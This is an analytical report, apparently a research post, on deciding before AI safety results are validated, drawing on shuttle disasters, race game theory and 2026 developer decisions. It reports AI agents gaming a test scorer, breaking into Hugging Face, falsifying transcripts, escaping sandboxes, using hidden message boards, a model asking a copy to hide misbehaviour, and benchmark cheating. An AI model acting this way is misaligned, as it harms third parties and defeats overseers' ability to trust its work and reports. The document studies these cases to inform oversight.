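In most of these failures, people trusted a method in one range because it had some support in another. The erosion model covered rings that had sealed, Crater covered small debris, and Boeing's assessment covered a weaker version of MCAS. Each was already familiar when someone applied it to a case it did not fit. A developer that used a training method from Chen and colleagues' study on a model far larger than any they tested would also be extrapolating, and should say so in its safety case.

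NASA also treated past success as validation. Mulloy pointed to 24 successful shuttle flights under the existing launch rules, and before Columbia a NASA slide noted that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. Such a record rules out less than it seems to. If the chance of disaster on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 24 flights, this stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 12%. With 112 flights, the limit is about 2.6%, or one disaster in 38 flights. These limits also assume that the next flight is like the earlier ones, which a launch at 26°F was not. By the same formula, a developer that sees no deception in 1,000 test conversations can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and only for conversations like those in the test.

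People sometimes relaxed a safety standard after a result failed to meet it. Feynman described NASA doing this with the turbine blades of the space shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule was that an engine could fly for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing, and the FAA counted a crack as a failure. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, adjusted for power, NASA set the limit at that time instead of half of it. It then counted only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. NASA had a reason for each step, and Feynman accepted that inspecting the blades for cracks might have been enough. But nobody had shown that a crack always grows too slowly to break a blade during a flight.

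Warnings also got shorter as they rose through the organisation. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis with the conclusion that low temperature made leaks more likely. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and had no mention of temperature. A safety case based on thousands of AI-generated findings will have to condense them far more than this, so somebody should check what it leaves out.

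Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly and his managers drew different conclusions from the same charts, and he objected. A developer whose agents are all copies of one model may get fewer such objections, because the copies share the same blind spots.

### The decisions nobody investigated

The cases above are famous because they ended in failure. Governments do not hold inquiries into launches that went well, so these cases cannot show how often acting on an unvalidated analysis leads to disaster.

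Some decisions to go ahead without full testing have turned out well. In April 1968 the second Saturn V, the rocket built to carry astronauts to the Moon, shook violently and lost two engines in flight. Engineers tested their repairs only on the ground. NASA, worried that the Soviet Union would reach the Moon first, put a crew on the next Saturn V and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial. A later trial reported 91.6% efficacy, although outside scientists questioned the data.

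The shuttle's history contains successes of this kind. Mulloy waived his launch constraint for six flights before Challenger, and foam is known to have come off the same part of the tank on six flights before Columbia. All of those crews came home, but ignoring the same problems then killed seven people on Challenger and seven on Columbia. The earlier flights show why the people involved felt that experience was on their side. They don't show that the risk was one in seven, because investigators counted backwards from a disaster, and a series chosen this way always ends in a disaster.

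No inquiry on the scale of these has counted the people who died because confirming a sound result took too long. People died because the FDA waited for two months of follow-up, even if the wait was justified, and a study of disasters caused by haste leaves such deaths out.

To estimate how often unvalidated analyses fail, someone would have to list the decisions based on them before knowing the outcomes. An aviation regulator could take every safety waiver it granted in one year and track how each turned out. An AI developer could more easily log each unvalidated result when first relying on it, then later record whether it held up.

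## Game-theoretic models of racing ahead of validation

In several of these cases, including the 737 MAX and Castle Bravo, the people in charge were worried about a rival. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to work out when rivalry would lead AI developers to skip safety work that they would all prefer to do. In most of their models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

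### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Checking AI-generated research before using it would count towards *s*, because it takes time and makes the AI safer.

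A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter *μ* sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* on average, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and the cut makes that win riskier, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

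*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 4, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If *μ* is only 1, cutting corners matters much more to who wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If each team knows its own capability, the weak teams take risks and the strong ones can afford precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. A leader that is ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of Δ/*e* before the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 4:

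| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 45.2% |

Increasing enmity never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is the column where the risk falls from 4.7% to 4.0% as the number of teams rises from two to five. Only weak teams take risks in that column, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

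The surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous is also the least robust. It fails, for example, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows every team's capability. The result also depends on the best score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so that a small lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are nearly decisive, because otherwise a leader gains little by cutting safety to protect a narrow lead.

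Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that by 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### Two developers and one decision

Suppose two equally able developers are each finishing a powerful model and must decide whether to validate their agents' safety research first. The winner gets a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, each developer loses *X* and nobody gets the prize. The winner causes a disaster 5% of the time if it validated the research and 20% of the time if it didn't. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips validation, it wins 80% of the time.

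When one developer skips, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. The expected payoffs are:

- both validate: 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05*X* = 47.5 − 0.05*X* each;
- one skips: 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.17*X* = 64 − 0.17*X* for the skipper, and 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.17*X* = 19 − 0.17*X* for its rival;
- both skip: 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*X* = 40 − 0.2*X* each.

| Cost of disaster (*X*) | Both validate | Lone skipper | Lone validator | Both skip |
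|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 47 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 30 | −15 | 0 |
| 800 | 7.5 | −72 | −117 | −120 |

At *X* = 100, a developer does better by skipping validation, whether its rival validates (47 against 42.5) or skips (20 against 2). Both therefore skip and get 20 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both validated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI race as one.

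The label fits only if *X*, the loss from a disaster, is low enough. If the rival validates, validating is the better reply when 47.5 − 0.05*X* > 64 − 0.17*X*, or *X* > 137.5. If the rival skips validation, validating is the better reply when 19 − 0.17*X* > 40 − 0.2*X*, or *X* > 700. Between 137.5 and 700, each developer does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, both validating or both skipping. Above 700, validating is better whatever the rival does.

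The measures needed to get both developers to validate therefore depend on how bad they think a disaster would be. Below 137.5, they need enforcement, because each would gain by breaking a promise to validate even if it were sure the other would keep it. Between 137.5 and 700, a developer that trusts its rival to validate has no reason to cheat. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a way to work out how much trust this takes, by weighting each payoff by the probability that the rival cooperates. At *X* = 200, a developer should validate if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do so, and at *X* = 400 the threshold falls to 22%.

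Without that trust, developers can be stuck in a race that they expect to leave them worse off. If *X* is between 200 and 700, it is stable for both to skip, even though each then has a negative expected payoff. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. Once the market is large enough, firms race to build AI with general human-level ability even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

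Other recent models also have these three ranges. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. When the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, by the paper's formulas a joint pause is stable once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is always better. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

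Unequal rivals are harder to restrain. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the harm from a disaster would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the other state races, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, however, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back a risky technology until it has caught up.

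The relevant *X* is the loss as the decision-maker sees it. A company can lose at most everything it has, but a disaster might cause the public far greater losses. Its managers might also care about the public or their own survival, but *X* could be below 137.5 for a purely commercial developer and far above 700 for society as a whole.

### What an unchecked safety claim does

Developers' beliefs about the risk of skipping validation matter as much as their beliefs about the time and resources validation takes. AI agents can change these beliefs very easily by producing a persuasive safety claim that nobody has checked.

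When *X* = 200, two developers that trust each other would both validate. Suppose their agents write a long, careful report concluding that the deception method works, and both developers lower their estimate of the risk of skipping from 20% to 10%. Each now expects 54 from skipping alone, compared with 37.5 if both validate. If its rival skips, each expects 25 from skipping too and only 1 from validating. The developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma, so both skip. If the report is wrong and the risk is still 20%, the actual expected value for each is 0.

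With the lower estimate, trust can help only if *X* is above 612.5, and validating is always better only if *X* is above 2,600. If the developers believed, because of the report, that skipping validation was as safe as validating, they would skip it no matter how bad a disaster would be.

At *X* = 400, both developers will skip validation even if only one of them believes the report's 10% figure. That developer will skip whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is then to skip too, even if it believes the correct figure of 20%.

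Even a correct safety result can lead companies to take more risk. The research group Modeling Cooperation describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but companies may respond by building riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. A company that is already building the most capable system it can is an exception, because it can't take more risk in this way and so the breakthrough makes its system safer.

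Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates this effect in a model of three competing labs. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when each lab puts half its computing power into making models more capable. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. In general, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. If the labs wrongly believed that safety research had improved, they would speed up just as much, and the chance of catastrophe would rise slightly above 75%.

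### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that one developer takes the whole prize. If second place were worth something whenever the race ended safely, developers would have much less reason to skip validation. At *X* = 100, a second prize of about 16 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and with a second prize above 75, validating is always better. Askell and colleagues point out that later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so being first is not always an advantage, and they also doubt that AI development has a finish line.

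If the race continues from one model to the next, a developer that skips validation can expect its rival to retaliate. At *X* = 100, skipping once gains the developer 4.5, but if the rival then skips every time, the developer loses 22.5 in each later round. Leaving aside the chance that a disaster ends the race, validating is worthwhile if the developer gives each round at least a sixth of the weight of the one before. The threat of retaliation fails if both developers expect the next model to be decisive, because neither could retaliate afterwards. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

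*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an ongoing race between two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, pacing is stable but racing is not.

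Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. A firm can avoid all risk by advancing exactly as fast as safety does, so the faster safety advances, the less the firm gives up by holding back. In one illustration, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and pacing can be stable once the risk measure reaches 0.5. If safety advanced at nine tenths of their top speed, 0.1 would be enough. In Gan's model, labs have no such safe speed, so they speed up when safety research improves. Whether more validation capacity would slow the race or speed it up therefore depends partly on whether a developer that stays within what it has checked is safe.

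The firms also have to see each other speed up. If they can hide new models for months before release, one can build a lasting lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team can use what it learns only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. In a continuing race, it can also use the information to catch a rival that breaks an understanding.

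All these models assume the players know the chance of disaster. Real developers do not know whether skipping validation raises it from 5% to 20% or only to 6%, and validation is one way they could find out. Askell and colleagues note that a company overconfident about its system may unintentionally fail to cooperate.

Reputation could make skipping validation less attractive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public finds out a developer ignored safety, in which case the developer loses all its benefit. In the example, if a developer that skipped validation and won had more than about a 7% chance of losing the prize this way, validating together would be stable at *X* = 100. Above 45%, validating would always be better. But outsiders may never find out that a developer skipped validation if its agents can write a safety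 case that looks the same whether or not anyone checked the research.

A regulator could do the same with fines. At *X* = 100, an expected fine above 4.5 makes validating together stable, and one above 18 makes validating the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of those who skip validation, the fine itself has to be twice as large.

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to everyone. If one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two still devote 35% of their computing power to it, down from 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to slow down as much as the first, the chance would fall to 6%. These figures depend heavily on inputs that Gan assumed, including the 75%, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages.

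### A race to the top

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that competition can also raise safety standards. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it because they don't want to look worse. His main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it before it had any commercial value, and other companies later took it up.

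This can happen in the two-developer example. Suppose customers and job applicants prefer a developer that validates, so validating earns it a bonus whether or not it wins the race. The bonus has the same effect as a fine for skipping validation. At *X* = 100, a bonus above 4.5 makes it stable for both developers to validate, and one above 18 makes validating better for each developer whatever the other does. Competition for the bonus would then push both developers towards safety.

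The argument is strongest for practices that outsiders can see. Anyone can see whether a company publishes interpretability research, but a customer can't see whether anyone reran the experiments behind its safety case. Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. They think drug companies most likely avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised minimum standards. A race to the top in validation would probably need outside checks too, because otherwise companies could win the bonus just by looking careful.

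A careful developer can also help by publishing a good trusted check that makes validation faster for everyone. Its rivals then lose less time by validating and gain less by skipping. Suppose this reduces a lone skipper's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. At *X* = 100, the skipper's payoff falls from 47 to 34, which is less than the 42.5 it would get by validating. A lone validator's payoff rises from 2 to 24, which is more than the 20 it would get by skipping too. Each developer now does better by validating whatever its rival does, so neither trust nor enforcement is needed. This works only if the check is fast and reliable, and many of the checks alignment research needs take months.

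Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. In September 2026, he called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

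## What AI developers did when safety evidence lagged

Competition gives AI developers a reason to go ahead before anyone has validated their safety research, but they do not always do so. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly described several decisions they had made with incomplete safety evidence. Anthropic released a model although it could barely show that the model was under one of the company's own danger thresholds, and it dropped a promise to pause. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice and held back a model it had planned to release.

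### Releasing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, along with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities, so the company had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. If the model could, Anthropic would have to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

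Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, but its *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to be useful. In one test, which involved making a piece of code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count of yes answers was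 zero out of 16.

Following up with the five was sensible, because several had given other answers that did not fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the eleven who had given the more convenient answer. If one of them had misread the question in the other direction, nobody would have noticed. Anthropic also set no pass mark beforehand and only expected that a model over the threshold would get many yes answers across most kinds of work. It is therefore hard to know whether the original five would have changed the decision.

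Anthropic called its argument that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it wrote a sabotage risk report to the standard required of a model that had crossed it. Customers were already using the model when Anthropic published the report on 10 February, so outsiders could not read the safety argument before then. METR (2026) reviewed the report's main claims, including that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

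#### Claude's part in its own assessment

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. It judged the risk insignificant because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

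The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence may have come from tests that the model helped repair. Anthropic also had evidence that depended less on those tests, including reports from staff who had used the model and assessments by outside groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It still warned that teams on schedules this tight may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

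Claude also did other parts of the assessment. Anthropic ran automated audits of thousands of transcripts and tried using Claude to compare results across models. The comparison showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test. People had found the same fault in the previous model by reading transcripts, so in this case the AI check at least matched a human one.

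Some checking continued after the release. In February and March, Anthropic lowered three of the model's benchmark scores because a better detector had found cheating or unintended solutions that the original one missed. The largest correction was about a quarter of a percentage point, which made no practical difference, but a similar delay in a safety test could matter more.

Outside testers also had little time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had one week to test whether Opus 4.6 could help experts with biological weapons. An interviewee in *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) said independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get only five days.

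Anthropic had also changed one of its warning thresholds. In a trial of how much the model helps experts plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, it had earlier treated an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model would have to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. The change didn't affect the release of Opus 4.6, because participants using that model averaged 6.6 errors. Anthropic gave a reason and published both figures, so readers could at least see that the standard had changed.

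### Anthropic's pause pledge

Later in February, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. The old policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The new one dropped that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that capability thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed one. Its trouble with Opus 4.6 that same month supports the second argument.

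The first argument is about a coordination problem, since keeping a unilateral pledge can put a company at a disadvantage. But a firm pledge also gives rivals a reason to expect restraint. By giving up its firm pledge, Anthropic lost that benefit and removed a rule that outsiders could have held it to. The practical loss is harder to judge because Anthropic never announced a pause under the old pledge.

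In August, after OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic said its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. It also said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by December, both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported.

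Public criticism of the change peaked on 18 November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the abandoned pledge. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures show that people with very different aims distrust the company's position, but they are not evidence of how safe its models are.

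### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had weakened the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, according to Axios.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. Around 700 joined the attack.

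Many of the agents had tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible. These agents looked for a way to trick the scoring program into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Agents also worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

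The attack succeeded between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, more than a week after the attack ended.

#### What the earlier assurance had missed

On 26 June, less than two weeks before the experiment began, METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI later used in the experiment. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

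The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR left out attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

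OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless called all this "a reassuring sign", reasoning that because OpenAI had noticed and reported fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies.

This reasoning was weak because a company cannot infer how many incidents it misses from the number it catches. If monitors catch 30 incidents, the true total could be 31 or 300. Planted misbehaviour, like the planted errors in papers, would help the company estimate the share its monitors catch.

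METR had credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring the models its staff used, but the attack came from an evaluation. OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. It has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, a month before METR published its evaluation.

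METR's mistake was limited, though, because it had focused much more on what the model could do than on whether it was aligned, and the main model in the attack was a different one that OpenAI had not released. METR also warned in June that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. It told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

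OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes another case in which the company's own tests missed problems. During limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods, staff saw new kinds of failure that none of the pre-deployment evaluations had caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. Delayed validation worked as it should here, since real use exposed the problem while only a few people had access.

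#### Investigating agents with agents

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". The transcripts were difficult for an AI to review because some of the agents under investigation had learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. An automated search found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but it missed several cases the investigators knew about.

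The search used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the original experiment, so any blind spot of that model could have affected both the agents' behaviour and the analysis of it. The falsifications the investigators saw were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They disclosed these weaknesses and stand by their conclusions. Even so, the most detailed independent account of a major safety incident depends partly on AI work that people had no time to check.

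Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators also could not examine how well its safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or what fixes the company planned.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

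As evidence for slowing down, OpenAI mainly cited the attack and a preliminary finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said that its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of such risks. Axios reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, also told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

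OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. In the meantime, it ran smaller experiments to study how the models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also moved safety research to the new, more secure systems ahead of other work. Of the decisions described here, delaying the largest run comes closest to limiting the pace of development to what the company could check, because that run had to wait for results from the smaller experiments.

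OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, and it reported great cost and delay to its research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described both a pause and a shift of resources towards safety. But OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new rules.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public heard about it only around 25 September, when OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

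No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need to pause again as new problems appeared. The company alone decided when it was confident enough and gave no measurable condition for restarting.

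OpenAI later described the new safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. It said it had built an offline environment for training and used its strongest models to attack the barriers around it. The models found several weaknesses. People can confirm a successful attack by repeating it, as curl's maintainers do with reproducers. A failure to find more weaknesses is much harder to interpret, since the models might have lacked the ability or not tried hard enough.

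### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful to customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also kept trying when their tasks were impossible.

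Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described it more strongly, as a choice not to release the model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait for a new model was fairly short.

Here OpenAI acted on a bad test result, while in August it had stopped partly because it did not yet have enough evidence. A delay is easier to justify with a bad result, because somebody can point to what went wrong. NASA's managers had asked for that kind of proof before the Challenger launch, and the engineers could not give it. On the day of the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue, by requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning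 run.

### What companies do not disclose

No developer is publicly known to have based a major decision mainly on unvalidated AI-generated alignment research. The release of Opus 4.6 comes closest. Claude repaired tests and ran audits for that release, but people decided the most difficult question in a survey, and both staff and outside groups tested the model. The assurance before the Hugging Face attack failed because people were too reassured by incomplete monitoring, not because they relied on a false research result produced by an AI.

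The lack of public examples is weak evidence that teams rarely drop a safeguard because an AI agent concluded in a paper that it was unnecessary. A company that delays a product or stops a training run has something to announce, and it may gain credit for being careful. But a team can drop a safeguard quietly, with no missed launch date to explain. Outsiders would probably hear about it only if something went wrong, and even then an investigation might not cover it.

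Companies also control much of what outside assessors publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work.

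METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future. It said this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but not its substantive conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a similar voluntary exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents used inside their companies. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it, but readers cannot check this.

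Ranking the companies by how many problems they have admitted would be unfair. OpenAI has announced more pauses than Anthropic, but it also had to explain an attack. A company with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may have looked less carefully. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that Opus 4.6 had debugged the tests used to evaluate it. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the scores, and other developers may be doing the same without disclosing it.

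## Proposals to slow or hold AI capability while results are checked

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, it alone decided when to start again. Others have proposed slowdowns with rules set in advance. The mildest would make a developer wait two weeks before using a new model to help build the next one. The most drastic would stop the development of more capable AI for decades.

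Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sets out the basic case for having such brakes. (He works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.) In his account, developing advanced AI safely depends on three factors:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
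- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

The deception method would count as safety progress if it works, and finding out whether it does is mostly risk evaluation. Both take time, which capability restraint provides. Carlsmith expects AI agents to greatly speed up alignment research, but how much time they have still matters. He argues that some opponents of restraint accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and that their plan amounts to dying in those scenarios.

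His argument supports having the option to slow down, but it leaves open what to limit and for how long. The main proposals differ on both:

| Design | What it limits | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (14 days, or 60 to 90) | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Capability research with older models; safety research with the new one | A date |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | The start of the next large training run | All other research | The company's own satisfaction with its progress |
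| Nine-month bar | Use of recent models for AI research | AI research with older models | Each model reaching nine months |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Computing power left for capability research | Service to customers; published safety research | A government decision to change the shares |
| Plan A, an international slowdown | New algorithms and the speed of scaling | Public research; growth in computing power | Very high confidence in alignment |
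| Plan S, an international halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models; narrow AI | A long record of success in alignment, and expert consensus |

### Waiting periods

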